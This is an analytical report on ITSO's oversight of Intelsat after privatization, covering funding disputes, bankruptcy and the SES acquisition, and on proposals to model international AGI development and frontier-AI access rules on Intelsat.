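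ITSO also drafted a template agreement for other operators, which is stricter than the company's. It would let ITSO end the agreement after a breach that negotiation did not resolve. The operator would then have to stop using the frequencies within 60 days, unless it started arbitration within 30 days. The operator would also have to put $700,000 into a fund for ITSO's legal costs. The company's 2001 agreement gives ITSO no such right to end it, so ITSO would have more power over a newcomer with one satellite than over the company that runs most of the system. As of October 2025, the template had not yet been formally adopted.

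### If the company refused to serve a country

If the company stopped serving Chad because another government had asked it to, without any law requiring it, the breach would be clear. If it instead offered service at a price Chad could not afford, ITSO would have to show that the price was outside normal commercial practice. That would be hard on a route with little traffic and high costs, where a country most needs protection.

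ITSO could negotiate and then, if it could pay for the case, go to arbitration. If the company ignored the ruling, ITSO could ask a court to enforce it. If the Assembly decided that the company was misusing its frequencies, ITSO could also ask the United States or Britain to apply the treaty amendment.

These two governments would have the real power, because ITSO can advise them but cannot cancel a license. For example, under the members' existing procedure for frequency coordination, ITSO has 30 days to raise concerns about coverage or lifeline users before the United States or Britain sends the ITU certain frequency notifications for the company, but the government makes the decision. Both governments have treaty obligations of their own, so another member could take either government to arbitration for breaking them.

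Taking frequencies away would also hurt every other customer on the satellite. A regulator's threat is more believable when the company needs permission for something, such as a sale or license transfer, because the regulator can then demand a promise without disconnecting anyone. The duties have mostly held up this way since 2001, as the company's changes of ownership show.

### Private owners and missing reports

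According to ITSO (2026), a strategic plan by the Director General, the company stopped giving ITSO information in 2005, the year private investors took it over. The Assembly responded in 2006 by listing what the company's reports should cover, including network plans, customers, revenue and quality of service. The company provided this information until the third quarter of 2018, when it stopped supplying the full quarterly figures.

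The dates are evidence, but not proof, that the new owners cared less about ITSO. The company may also have disputed how much it had to disclose. The contract requires it to provide "sufficient information" to show that it is meeting its duties, and it could argue that profit forecasts go beyond this. ITSO had a stronger case for information about customers and coverage, since it could hardly judge whether countries had service without knowing who the customers were.

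The missing reports did not necessarily mean that countries had lost service. Katkin found service intact in 2005, and ITSO's complaints in its recent reports are mostly about money, information and orbital positions, not about countries the company cut off. The complaints still matter, because a supervisor without information could take a long time to notice that a country was losing service.

### The dispute over money

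In 2001, the members set aside enough money to run ITSO for twelve years. After that, the company had to pay an amount that its chief executive and ITSO's Director General would negotiate in good faith, up to $1.8 million a year in 2013 dollars. The contract set no minimum.

ITSO says the company stopped negotiating in good faith in 2019 and that it took the company to arbitration. ITSO had a contingency fund for legal costs, which the company topped up with $424,689 that December. The case used up the fund. The company then went bankrupt in 2020, and the arbitration ended without a ruling.

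The account of bad faith comes from ITSO, which had a direct interest in a larger budget. The company could have answered that it had paid into the legal fund as required, and that $1.8 million was a maximum rather than an amount it owed. Whoever was right about the budget, the outcome shows a serious weakness in the contract. The company has no further duty to refill the fund, so ITSO no longer has money reserved for another case.

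### The 2020 bankruptcy

Bankruptcy also threatened the Public Services Agreement. Under American law, a bankrupt company can reject an "executory" contract, meaning one under which both sides still have substantial duties. The other side is usually left with a claim for damages. Damages would have been a poor substitute for a promise to connect every country, because ITSO's own financial loss would have been small compared with the losses of people who could no longer make a call.

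ITSO argues that the agreement is not executory. This is a reasonable reading, because the text describes the company's public duties as payment for the assets it received in 2001, so ITSO had already done its main part, like a seller who has delivered the goods. A creditor could answer that ITSO still has work to do under the agreement, including reviewing reports and mediating disputes. ITSO's working group still wanted a paper on the question in October 2025, five years after the bankruptcy began, so the members evidently still considered the risk serious.

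The agreement survived the bankruptcy, and the American licenses probably protected it better than this argument did. Rejecting the agreement could have put the company's right to use the old Intelsat frequencies in doubt, and without frequencies the satellites would have been worth much less to its creditors.

The members did little to strengthen the guarantee at the time. At an extraordinary Assembly in August 2020, the Director General proposed several revisions to the contract, but the Assembly only took note of them. It could not have imposed them anyway, because any change to the contract needs the company's consent.

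The company also lost a satellite to a technical failure before its next sale. Intelsat 33e, at 60 degrees east over the Indian Ocean, failed on 19 October 2024, and every customer on it lost service. ITSO (2024) reported the loss to its members. The Public Services Agreement excuses failures outside the company's control, and the company could still meet the coverage duty with another satellite in the same part of the orbit. The duty keeps countries within reach of a satellite but does not prevent interruptions in service.

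### The sale to SES

SES, a satellite operator based in Luxembourg, announced in April 2024 that it would buy the company Intelsat. In comments to the FCC that September, ITSO accepted that a stronger company might serve its members better, but asked for a more suitable approach to its own funding and firm assurances that the license conditions would continue.

According to *Approbation de la FCC pour l'acquisition d'Intelsat par SES* (Masambu, 2025), a letter from ITSO's outgoing Director General, the FCC approved SES's purchase of Intelsat on 11 July 2025. SES completed the purchase on 17 July. ITSO's *Informe de la Directora General sobre la adquisición de Intelsat por SES* (2026) quotes the FCC's finding that the sale would not affect Intelsat's ability to maintain global coverage and connectivity or to provide nondiscriminatory access. The FCC also found that the sale changed neither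 Intelsat's duties nor the ITSO conditions in its licenses.

This independently supports ITSO's claim that the duties continue, but the FCC considered only what the sale would change. It did not find that the company had always met its duties, or that ITSO had enough money to supervise them. The passage also leaves out lifeline customers, whose contracts had already ended.

It is less clear whether SES itself has taken on the duties. ITSO argues that it has, because the Public Services Agreement binds the company's successors. But the FCC's findings refer to Intelsat's duties, and buying a company's shares does not normally make the buyer a party to its contracts. *ITSO : la France défend la couverture satellitaire de l'outre-mer*, an article in the French trade publication Télé Satellite et Numérique, reports that only the Intelsat subsidiary now has the duties under American law.

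The difference could matter as SES combines the two fleets. If only the subsidiary is bound, SES might move new satellites and profitable customers elsewhere in its business, leaving the subsidiary just enough capacity to meet the coverage duty. Countries would then have no guaranteed access to the newer satellites. If SES is bound directly, ITSO can argue that the access duty covers more of its system, though the contract refers only to the "Intelsat system." The license conditions prevent SES from taking over the old Intelsat frequencies without the duties, but they don't obviously cover satellites that SES runs on other frequencies.

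By October 2025, Britain had also not confirmed that its authorizations would carry the duties over to a new owner. ITSO wanted the same kind of assurance from Britain that it believed the FCC had given.

### The new funding agreement

SES and ITSO signed a three-year funding agreement on 8 December 2025. The amounts in ITSO's strategic plan show how far the budget has fallen:

| | Dollars a year |
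|---|---|
| ITSO's budget in fiscal 2018 | 1.8 million |
| The same budget in 2025 dollars | 2.4 million |
| Budget that members approved for fiscal 2026 | 1.355 million |
| SES's payment for fiscal 2026 to 2028 | 1.2 million |

SES's payment is about 11 percent less than the approved budget and half the 2018 budget, adjusted for inflation. But it gives ITSO a steady income for three years, which it had lacked. ITSO says its relations with SES are much more cooperative than those with the previous owners.

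The payment does not solve the problem of legal costs. ITSO's working group had wanted SES to agree on a way to pay for any future arbitration. But the strategic plan, written more than two months after the funding agreement, still describes the lack of such money as a major challenge. ITSO is therefore well placed to cooperate with SES but would struggle to pursue a legal dispute against it.

The working group also recommended changes to the Public Services Agreement's terms on funding, information, disputes and possible penalties for failing to meet the duties. In February 2026 the new Director General, Renata Brazil-David, advised the members to wait until the relationship with SES had developed, and she saw no strong reason for SES to consider an amendment at that point. Her view of ITSO's bargaining power is realistic, but waiting has a drawback. SES might have been more willing to accept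 stronger duties while it still needed approval for the purchase, and ITSO has less to offer in return now that the sale is complete.

### The 2026 Assembly

The members met in Washington from 30 September to 2 October 2026. According to ITSO's *News and Events*, 85 of them (57 percent) took part, down from 94 at the previous Assembly in 2024. That is respectable for an organization that no longer controls any satellites, although membership is free and many governments can send someone from their embassy.

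The Assembly confirmed SES's commitment to support ITSO from 2026 to 2028, according to Télé Satellite et Numérique. Because the duties rest on the subsidiary, the governments also looked closely at its statements of intent, which the United States supported. These statements are weaker than an amended contract, but American support makes them somewhat stronger because the FCC controls most of what the company would lose by breaking them.

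The members also re-elected Azerbaijan to the committee that advises the Director General, according to Trend's *Azerbaijan re-elected to ITSO Advisory Committee* (2026). The agenda included the legal opinion on bankruptcy, the template for other operators and possible revisions to the agreement with SES, but it does not show whether the Assembly adopted any of them. The Director General had recommended only that the members take note of her plan to wait on the revisions.

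France used the meeting to defend satellite coverage for its overseas territories. It worried about keeping the frequencies and about what would happen to the Intelsat 18 satellite after December 2026. Belzamine, in *Télécommunications : la France défend le maintien de la couverture satellitaire mondiale*, calls the satellite essential to those territories and links France's concerns to their public television service. France can afford to look for another supplier more easily than most ITSO members can. If SES does not replace Intelsat 18, the Public Services Agreement will still require a satellite over each ocean, but it does not entitle France to a replacement for Intelsat 18 or to the price it pays now.

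## Proposals for an Intelsat-style organization to develop AI

People who propose Intelsat as a model for AI mean its first years, when a few governments built a new technology together, rather than the private company and small supervisory body that came later. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar wrote the historical argument, which Forethought published in 2025. In January 2026 MacAskill proposed a design based on it, with named members, shares and voting rules.

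### What Intelsat's early years are supposed to prove

Forethought treats Intelsat as proof that governments can jointly build a technology with both commercial and strategic value. It says that the United States shared its satellites because of their strategic value, and that Intelsat broadly achieved what its founders wanted. One success shows that such a project can work, but not that it is likely to. Shared ownership may not have caused Intelsat's success, because American companies already had the technology.

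The second lesson is how to reach an agreement quickly. Governments signed the interim agreements only two years after the Communications Satellite Act. The United States was in a hurry, partly because telephone companies planned to expand their transatlantic cables by 1966, which could have ruined the market for satellites. To save time, the United States negotiated with few countries and postponed the hardest disputes by promising to renegotiate. A project to build AGI might need the same shortcuts if AGI is only a few years away.

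The interim agreement worked because both sides expected the American lead to shrink, so Europe accepted a weak position in 1964 in the expectation of a stronger one later. AGI could instead widen the lead of the country that controls it. Forethought concedes that the United States might then be less willing to trade later influence for early control. The allies would have a bigger problem, because a promise to renegotiate would be worth little if the United States no longer needed them when the talks began.

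The third lesson is that weighted votes, with supermajorities for important decisions, can leave the United States in charge and still give its allies real influence. The fourth is that a joint project can choose which version of a technology to build. Forethought's example is the choice of geostationary orbit, though there is only weak evidence that public policy determined that choice. An AI project could promote safe and useful applications by funding them, creating markets for them and banning dangerous ones. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), an overview of its work on the subject, suggests limiting mainly AI's ability to do AI research, while encouraging uses such as forecasting. Forethought acknowledges that it is uncertain whether developers can separate these abilities.

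The 2025 paper leaves open who should join, how to divide votes and benefits, how to enforce the rules, and which technologies to share. It also does not argue that a joint project is desirable.

### The January 2026 design

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) tentatively supports an Intelsat-style project run by a coalition of democracies. MacAskill compares this with an American government project, regulated private companies and a project led by the UN, and finds the coalition the best feasible option. His main doubts concern bureaucracy, concentrated power and how unusual the arrangement would be. In a footnote, he says he has grown more hesitant since first writing the note, partly because he now thinks ordinary commercial incentives are more likely to make AI safe. Forethought doesn't plan to pursue the research further, so it leaves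 the proposal as a sketch for others to improve.

The nine founders would be the Five Eyes countries, which already share intelligence (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), and four countries that the semiconductor industry depends on (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). They would divide the equity as follows:

| Owner | Equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52 percent | Yes |
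| The other eight founders together | 15 percent | Yes |
| Countries in good standing | 10 percent | Unclear |
| Later buyers, including companies | 23 percent | Countries only |

A country outside the project would be in good standing if it verifiably did not train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, and did not attack members. In return it would receive a share of 10 percent of the project's profits, limited access to the models and a promise that members would not use AI against its sovereignty. Members would stop trading in AI with countries that refused these terms. The project would distribute half of the 10 percent equally among countries and the other half by population. If it made a profit of $100 billion, and 100 countries with a total of 5 billion people were in good standing, each country would receive $50 million plus $1 per inhabitant. A country of 20 million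 people would then get $70 million, and the United States would get $52 billion.

The project would hire one or more existing AI companies to develop the AI, much as Intelsat hired satellite manufacturers. It would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt. This would speed up AI at first, which MacAskill accepts because it would give the project a large enough lead to slow down later. Members would need the project's approval to train a model outside it with more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, and inspectors would check that they were not teaching the model to automate AI research.

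Half the data centers would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of all the founding countries would have access to switches that could shut the data centers down. The project would also encrypt its model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and give each founder a part. Two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt the weights.

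Like the 1964 agreement, the draft treaty in the note's appendix is interim. Permanent arrangements would follow within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. But the draft has no rule for what happens if talks on the permanent arrangements fail.

### Who could win a vote

The United States can pass any ordinary decision by itself, and the other owners, who together have 48 percent, can't pass anything without it. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes. If every share carries a vote, the United States and the other eight founders together have 67 percent, barely more than they need. If one founder with more than a third of a percent refused, the rest would need votes from other countries.

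Companies can buy equity, but it gives them no vote. If they bought the whole 23 percent and it were excluded from the vote count, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5 percent of the vote, and could make every major decision by weighted vote alone. It would have the same power on the first day, before anyone had bought any of the 23 percent.

| Equity that other countries buy | Equity that carries votes | US share of votes | Further equity the US needs for two-thirds |
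|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77 | 67.5 percent | None |
| 1 | 78 | 66.7 percent | None |
| 11.5 | 88.5 | 58.8 percent | 7 |
| 23 | 100 | 52 percent | 14.7 |

The United States would therefore lose its two-thirds of the votes once other countries had bought more than 1 percent of the equity. This assumes that countries in good standing can vote their 10 percent. The note calls this share equity and bases votes on equity, but the draft treaty lists influence over decisions only as a benefit of membership. If these countries have no vote, the United States starts with 52 of the 67 percent that can vote, or 77.6 percent of the votes, and keeps two-thirds until other countries have bought more than 11 percent of the equity.

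The main text of the note also requires at least two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, to agree to a major decision, which makes these calculations less important. The United States would then always need five other founders, whoever had bought the shares. The draft treaty leaves this requirement out, probably by oversight, since the main text presents the rules for major decisions as a meaningful constraint on American power. The difference would matter most at the beginning, when the project chose its developer and set limits on the values it gave its AI. Under the draft treaty, the United States could make both choices alone.

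Refusing membership to a willing country is also a major decision. Under the founders' test, the United States would need five other founders to agree before it could keep China out. The note invites China to join and sets no limit on how much of the 23 percent one country may buy, so China could in principle own more than the eight smaller founders combined. American negotiators would presumably insist on changing this.

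### Closer to 1964 than to 1973

The design gives the United States roughly the position it had under Intelsat's interim agreements:

| | Intelsat, 1964 | Intelsat, 1973 | MacAskill's design |
|---|---|---|---|
| US votes | 61 percent at first, always a majority | At most 40 percent | 52 percent if all equity votes |
| Can the US pass ordinary decisions alone? | Yes | No, if they are matters of substance | Yes |
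| What does it need for major decisions? | 12.5 more votes | At least three other Governors and two-thirds of the votes, or nearly the whole Board | Two-thirds of the votes and six of the nine founders |
| Can the others outvote it? | No | Yes, if nearly all agree | No |

The numbers are also similar to those of 1964, when the United States needed 12.5 of the 39 votes that other members held, or 32 percent. Under the 2026 design, it would need 14.7 of 48, or 31 percent, if all equity carries votes. The founders' test makes the new rule stricter, and the threshold does not drop after 60 days to break a deadlock. Unlike the 1973 head count, which could pass a decision over American objections, the founders' test could only block one.

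The fixed shares also differ from Intelsat's 1973 formula, under which a member's ownership rose and fell with its use of the satellites. A country that came to rely heavily on the project's AI would pay more without owning more, and the United States would collect 52 percent of the profit from that country's payments. The 1973 formula would reduce this conflict, but it would make control of AGI depend on who bought the most of it, which might be hard to defend for a technology that could affect everyone.

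### Other designs for joint control

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposes a partnership of the US government, its allies and AI companies. He mentions Intelsat as one precedent but prefers the F-35 fighter program, which the United States leads and its partners help fund. The partners are divided into three tiers that reflect how much they pay and how much technology they receive. In the AI partnership, the United States would consult its allies and then decide, without giving them formal votes. Their main protection would be the ability to leave.

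This is formally weaker than MacAskill's founders' test, but it may be closer to what an American government would accept. Belfield also proposes starting with a pilot project that would order the next generation of chips in advance and train one model. The partnership would absorb competing projects only if the pilot went well. A failed pilot would do much less harm than a failed treaty that had already restricted training everywhere else.

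*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) gives China a central role. Its coalition would enforce limits on AI research, development and deployment, under a council initially made up of the United States and China that takes its active decisions by consensus. Either country could therefore block such a decision, whereas MacAskill's design would let the United States outvote China on most questions. A rival has much more reason to accept the consensus rule, but the rule suits a body that mainly restricts technology. A project that had to approve budgets and designs by consensus every month would probably stall.

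Governments could limit frontier AI first and develop it jointly later. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a joint development project as one condition for relaxing agreed limits, which would still bind everyone outside the project. Governments would already have inspectors and some experience of working together when the project began, but they would need a degree of coordination that the paper calls perhaps unprecedented.

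*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (Bostrom, 2025) proposes that private companies, rather than a new intergovernmental organization, develop AGI under government regulation and sell shares to investors around the world, including foreign governments. The model might cap each country's holding at, for example, 20 percent. It would be faster to set up than an Intelsat for AI because governments could start with existing companies and add treaties later.

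### Military value

Communications satellites had military uses, but AGI would have many more, including intelligence analysis, cyberattacks and weapons research. The United States might refuse to share it, and its export laws might stop officials from sharing it even if they wanted to. Those laws made it hard for Intelsat to get technical information about military satellites. Forethought replies that a small membership would reduce the problem, especially if the members were the Five Eyes countries, and that other members could join with less access to the technology. AI might also help members check that nobody was using the shared models for war.

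The small membership partly answers the objection, although the 2026 design adds four countries from outside the Five Eyes. Military use is a harder problem. Intelsat never had to carry secret military traffic, because the Pentagon could build its own satellites and the treaty exempted systems used only for national security. A frontier model that can do research or find weaknesses in software is useful to both companies and armies, so the project couldn't as easily leave military uses to a separate system. The Pentagon could train its own frontier model, but then the project would lose the monopoly it exists to create. If it relied on the shared model instead, four foreign governments could delay the model's deployment. MacAskill's design has no military exemption, and the United States would almost certainly demand one.

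### Private ownership and the cost

In the 1960s governments controlled the rockets and had long experience of regulating telephones. Private companies now develop frontier AI and own most of the chips. Forethought expects governments to become more involved as costs and security risks rise, but does not know when. The 2026 design offers companies contracts, very large training runs and the chance to buy equity to gain their support.

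A contract may not be enough to secure an AI company's cooperation. Bostrom points out that the company might prefer running its own complete project to working on someone else's. Boeing or Hughes could build satellites for Intelsat and keep their other customers, but an AI company would have to give up independent frontier training, which may be the main reason investors value the company. COMSAT is a better precedent for buying cooperation, since Congress gave it a profitable role before it had an existing business to give up.

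Governments could force companies to join, but Belfield thinks nationalization is very unlikely. Buying the companies would cost trillions of dollars, and taking them without full payment would start long legal fights. He expects companies to cooperate only if they can profit.

The project would also be expensive. Forethought projects that the largest training run could cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If countries in good standing paid nothing for their tenth of the equity and the other owners covered it in proportion to their shares, the United States would pay about $578 billion, the other eight founders $167 billion in total, and later buyers $256 billion. Those eight founders would pay an average of about $21 billion each, a large sum for New Zealand. Bostrom's plan has the advantage here because private investors could provide most of the money.

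Foreign governments might still prefer an Intelsat-style body for financial reasons. Bostrom acknowledges that the United States would collect most of the tax on an American company's profits, while an intergovernmental project could more easily exempt the other members' shares from tax. He also grants that people might see a collaboration between governments as more legitimate. A commenter on the LessWrong version of his paper objected that his proposal would legitimize a huge windfall for founders and early investors who had made AI more dangerous. Bostrom answered that governments could tax extreme gains at higher rates without confiscating them.

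### Leaks, and the risk that the United States takes over

Each additional member gives spies more people to recruit and more buildings to enter. Belfield cites Klaus Fuchs, a British citizen on the Manhattan Project who passed atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, though several of the project's other spies were American. He would put all the computing clusters in the United States, protected by American security agencies. He also notes that members of the Five Eyes and NATO already share very sensitive intelligence, so adding trusted allies need not make a project insecure.

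Private companies are not necessarily safer. When Belfield wrote in September 2024, none met the third of five security levels defined by the research institute RAND, which is meant to stop criminal groups and insiders. Protection against foreign states would require stricter vetting, isolated workplaces and limits on travel, which could drive away researchers. A government project could impose these rules more easily than a company whose competitors did not follow them.

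MacAskill proposes putting the data centers in several countries so that American officials can't seize them all. He accepts more exposure to espionage to protect the allies from the United States. Bostrom describes a precedent for the allies' fear of being cut off. Roosevelt promised Churchill in 1943 and 1944 that the two countries would keep cooperating on atomic energy after the war. Congress ended the cooperation in 1946, once the bomb worked, and Britain had to build its own at great expense.

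A treaty would give allies only a little more security. Under American law, Congress can override a treaty with a later statute, and the other side then has no remedy in American courts. Bostrom thinks shares in a company are safer, because the Constitution requires the government to compensate owners when it takes their property. But compensation protects an ally's money much better than its influence. If the United States seized an AGI company and paid every shareholder in full, Japan would get its investment back but have no say over AGI. In an example Bostrom himself gives, the Supreme Court awarded the Sioux money for land the United States had taken in breach of a treaty, but they refused it because they wanted the land.

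Technical controls might work better, depending on their design. If each founder could use the shutdown switches alone, New Zealand would have a stronger veto than any vote could give it. Bostrom suggests that data centers keep running as long as they receive signed messages from enough countries. If there were eight foreign founders and the centers required three messages, six governments would have to withhold theirs to stop the system.

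If each founder held an equal part of the key to the encrypted weights and any six parts could unlock the model, six foreign founders could unlock it without the United States, even though they could never win a vote to release it. A sensible treaty would also require the American part. Encryption would protect stored copies better than a model in use, since computers normally have to decrypt the weights to run it. A government that seized a working data center might find the decrypted weights there, unless the hardware prevented it.

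### Concentration of power

A monopoly on AGI could be more dangerous than competition. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that the first project to build AGI could become far more powerful than the rest of the world if AI then improved itself quickly, for a long time and without outside help. It calls this a de facto world government. An international project could therefore create the power its members wanted to control.

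Proponents reply that other governments would restrain the United States more effectively than its own institutions could in a purely national project. Each government would fear losing power to the others and would demand checks. Leaders of democracies also seldom want a dictatorship, so a majority in a group of them is unlikely to want one. The draft treaty includes suggested rules against making the AI loyal to one country or person.

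This is a fairly strong argument against an American government monopoly, but a weaker one against several private companies that watch and compete with each other. It also depends on the founders' test. If the United States could change the AI's loyalty rules alone, as the draft treaty would initially allow, the other governments would provide little restraint. Even with the test, the check would cover only decisions on the major list, which includes deploying a model but not starting or continuing its training. To limit training, members would have to adopt a separate safety policy by supermajority.

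People outside the founding countries would have even less protection. The founders would be wealthy allies of the United States with a small share of the world's population. MacAskill calls this unjust but possibly the only feasible way to get any international control. Under Bostrom's plan, wealthy investors would have most of the influence, although in principle anyone with enough money could buy a vote.

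### Slow decisions

International organizations can be slow, and a slow AI project could fall behind a competitor. To avoid this, Forethought proposes giving other countries influence over only a few decisions and having the United States run the project day to day. Intelsat's interim committee worked in a similar way and had a mixed record of meeting its deadlines.

The list of major decisions may be too long for an AI project. Intelsat chose a new generation of satellites every few years, but an AI project might want to deploy a new model every few months, and each deployment would need the support of six founders and two-thirds of the votes. Members could approve general conditions in advance, so that only unusual models needed a vote. A delay would sometimes be useful, since the allies might want more time to test a dangerous model. But if a rival were close behind, the United States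 would press for an emergency exception, and such exceptions could gradually remove the allies' main power.

Setting up the organization could also take too long if AI were advancing quickly, even if it took only two years, as Intelsat did. MacAskill therefore proposes working out the details now, in case an unexpected event makes governments willing to act.

### Why the United States might refuse

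The United States would give allies a veto over its most important decisions about AGI. In return, Forethought argues, it could share the cost, recruit foreign researchers and secure its supply of chips. If it refused, allies could withhold equipment, close their markets to American AI or build a rival project. MacAskill admits that many of these threats are far from likely today. He thinks governments would behave differently if they expected AGI soon and feared that another country would dominate them.

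The allies have more to bargain with than Europe had in 1964. The Netherlands is home to ASML, which makes machines that chip manufacturers currently can't replace. But MacAskill leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make Chinese participation more likely, though China may not join anyway. Taiwan is home to TSMC, the most important chip manufacturer, and perhaps has more leverage over the United States than any other partner. It could join later on other terms.

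Belfield considers whether the allies could build AGI without the United States, using Dutch and East Asian chip technology, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap energy from Canada, France and Scandinavia. The allies have much of the necessary technology, unlike the Europeans who considered a rival satellite system in 1963. He thinks a threat to proceed without the United States has some force but is not very credible, because Japan, South Korea and Taiwan depend on American military protection.

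American officials might therefore accept a joint project if the allies asked for little. The United States would give up much less by granting consultation, a share of the profits and a veto over a few decisions than by granting equal votes. Foreign shutdown switches are a much larger demand, and MacAskill acknowledges in a footnote that the United States might not tolerate them. He suggests that each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy only its own. With half the computing power on American soil, the allies could then reduce the project's capacity but not stop it, so they would still have to trust the United States to some extent.

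## Would Intelsat's access rules work for frontier AI

Most countries would deal with a joint AI project as customers, because only a few would own enough of it to affect a vote. Forethought's January 2026 design offers countries in good standing "cheap restricted API access." An API, or application programming interface, lets a customer's software send requests to a model running in someone else's data center. The customer gets answers but never holds the model weights, just as Intelsat's users got circuits but never controlled a satellite. The design's accompanying draft treaty also lets these countries buy access, but only to the models the project chooses to open to them, and it doesn't mention a low price.

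The draft also has no rules for sharing out scarce capacity, pricing it or hearing complaints about it. The 1971 Intelsat treaty had at least basic rules for all three. Forethought has not worked out how Intelsat's access procedures would apply to AI, so what follows is an extrapolation from the treaty, except where it cites evidence from 2026.

### One ministry's application

Suppose the health ministry of a small country outside the project wants a frontier model to help nurses in rural clinics. The country would first have to be in good standing, which Intelsat did not require. Members would decide by supermajority whether it had broken the rules against training frontier models and attacking members, including by cyberattack. Investigators often disagree about who was behind a cyberattack, and the accusing government could vote on the case. The ministry could lose access to the model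 over something its country's intelligence service may not have done.

The project would also have to decide who could apply. If only governments could, some would keep the best models from opposition newspapers or from competitors of a state-owned company. Intelsat had a similar problem with its Signatories. It did not let customers buy from it directly until 1992, and then only where national governments agreed. An AI project could allow direct purchases from the start.

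Technical approval would be cheaper than at Intelsat because the ministry would need computers and an internet connection rather than an earth station. It would also be more intrusive, because an AI provider has to judge who will use the model and how well they will protect it, whereas an engineer could measure whether an antenna met Intelsat's standard. Google already makes such judgments for Gemini 4 Argon, the model it announced in September 2026. According to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*, Google vets organizations in its early-access program, admits only approved teams and forbids them to share or resell their access.

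The ministry would then need capacity, which the project could measure in tokens (words or parts of words) per minute. The allotment would have to cover the clinics' busiest hour, not just their average use.

The bill might be modest. Argon's introductory price is $2 per million tokens sent and $10 per million received. If the clinics sent a million questions a month, each with 2,000 tokens of notes, and received answers of 500 tokens, the ministry would pay $9,000 a month. Google plans to double both prices later, which would raise the bill to $18,000 a month, or $216,000 a year. That is about a third of the annual cost of an early earth station, excluding the cost of circuits.

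A uniform charge for frontier AI would help poor countries less than it did at Intelsat. Intelsat's circuits cost more to provide on routes with little traffic, so equal rates moved money between regions. An AI model's answer to a question from Senegal costs about as much as its answer to the same question from France. Equal rates would still stop a monopoly from charging more to countries without an alternative, but they would provide little subsidy, and the 1971 rule would have prohibited a discount for a country that could not afford the normal price.

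If the project broke its promise, Intelsat's complaint procedure would be much too slow. The Assembly normally met every two years, and under the text in the United Nations Treaty Series, a Party could get an extraordinary meeting only with the support of a third of the Parties. Just setting up an arbitration tribunal could take about 100 days. By comparison, the United States cut off foreign users of two frontier models on 12 June 2026, and their developer, the American company Anthropic, restored general access to one of them 19 days later, on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). An AI project would need judges already in office who could order it to restore service within a day or two.

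Suspension would also have to be faster. Intelsat gave a Signatory three months to correct most breaches, but if someone used the ministry's account to attack a bank, the project would need to block the account within minutes. Staff could be allowed to block an account immediately and required to explain why within a few days. Suspending a whole country should require a vote, because most of its users would have done nothing wrong.

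### Enough computing for everyone

An equal price is of little use to a country that can't get capacity. Suppose the project can supply 100 units. The eight smaller founders want 25, and all the countries outside the founding group want 35. The United States at first wants 60, then starts using the model heavily for research and asks for 120. Depending on the allotment rule, the countries outside the founding group would get the following:

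| Allotment rule | United States asks for 60 | United States asks for 120 |
|---|---|---|
| Founders choose first | 15 | 0 |
| Everyone receives the same percentage of its request | 29 | 19 |
| The project reserves 30 units for countries outside the founding group | 30 | 30 |

All three rules can work with a uniform price. The first resembles Intelsat's reservation system, which protected existing customers and left COMSAT with about 59 percent of the capacity that American users could reach in 2000. The second rewards large customers for asking for more than they need. Only the third gives a small country a predictable amount.

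The project could divide reserved computing among countries by the formula that Forethought's draft uses for profits. If it reserved 10 percent of its computing, and 100 countries with a combined 5 billion people were in good standing, a country of 20 million would get 0.07 percent of all the project's computing, or 700 chips if the project had a million. The clinics would probably need far fewer, so the country could use the rest elsewhere or sell the time back to the project.

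The owners could still weaken the reservation by moving chips from serving customers to training the next model. To prevent this, the reservation would have to be a share of all the project's computing, including training. The owners would resist this most when they were closest to an important advance, because each reserved chip would then slow their own research.

A country or company that loses computing capacity can't always buy more. The Chinese developer Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months and rents much of its computing abroad. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a person familiar with Moonshot's operations told Reuters that the interval could grow to a year or more if the company lost all its overseas computing, because China did not have enough to make up the difference. This is an anonymous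 estimate about training a model, which takes much more computing than answering a ministry's questions, but a country that wanted to develop its own AI could face the same shortage.

### The same price for a weaker model

Intelsat charged equal rates only within each type of use, and its Board defined the types. An AI project with the same rule could define the full model and a restricted version as separate types, then give its members the full model and everyone else the restricted one. This would comply with the rule as long as all customers of each type paid the same rate.

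Companies already release models in tiers:

| Model | Who got access first | What other users got |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Selected organizations in Anthropic's Project Glasswing | No access at first |
| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | Trusted Glasswing partners | Fable 5, the same underlying model with more safeguards |
| Gemini 4 Argon, September 2026 | Vetted cybersecurity partners | A promise of later access, with no public date |

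The Glasswing group had about 200 members by June, according to NDTV Profit's *Explained* (2026). OpenAI also restricts its strongest cyber functions, and the public version of its GPT-6 Astra refuses advanced cyber requests.

Giving defenders Mythos first makes sense because they can repair programs before criminals attack them. Anthropic says the model found thousands of software vulnerabilities. But a hospital in Kenya may run the same vulnerable software as one in Ohio. If only the American hospital's suppliers have the model, the Kenyan hospital has to hope that those suppliers also fix the parts it uses.

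A project could reduce this problem by basing access tiers on the user's purpose and security, never on nationality. A qualified hospital network in any eligible country could then apply for the strongest cyber functions. Each restriction could also expire after six months unless the members renewed it, so that a temporary head start did not become permanent. Countries with trained security staff would still have an advantage, but others could improve their position by training more people.

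Hidden restrictions would be harder to deal with. Ferren, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War*, notes that Anthropic apologized on 11 June after people learned it had silently limited Fable 5's answers to users it suspected of copying its technology. A ministry might never realize it was getting worse answers than it should, whereas a telephone company would soon notice a missing circuit.

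Inspectors could send the same questions from accounts in different countries and compare the results. A model's answers vary, so they would have to repeat each question many times to distinguish a restriction from chance. The project could also be required to tell users when it blocked a request or substituted a weaker model. Anthropic now tells users when it sends a blocked Fable 5 request to an older model. These notices would reveal unequal service, but making it fairer would require a rule on who qualifies for each tier.

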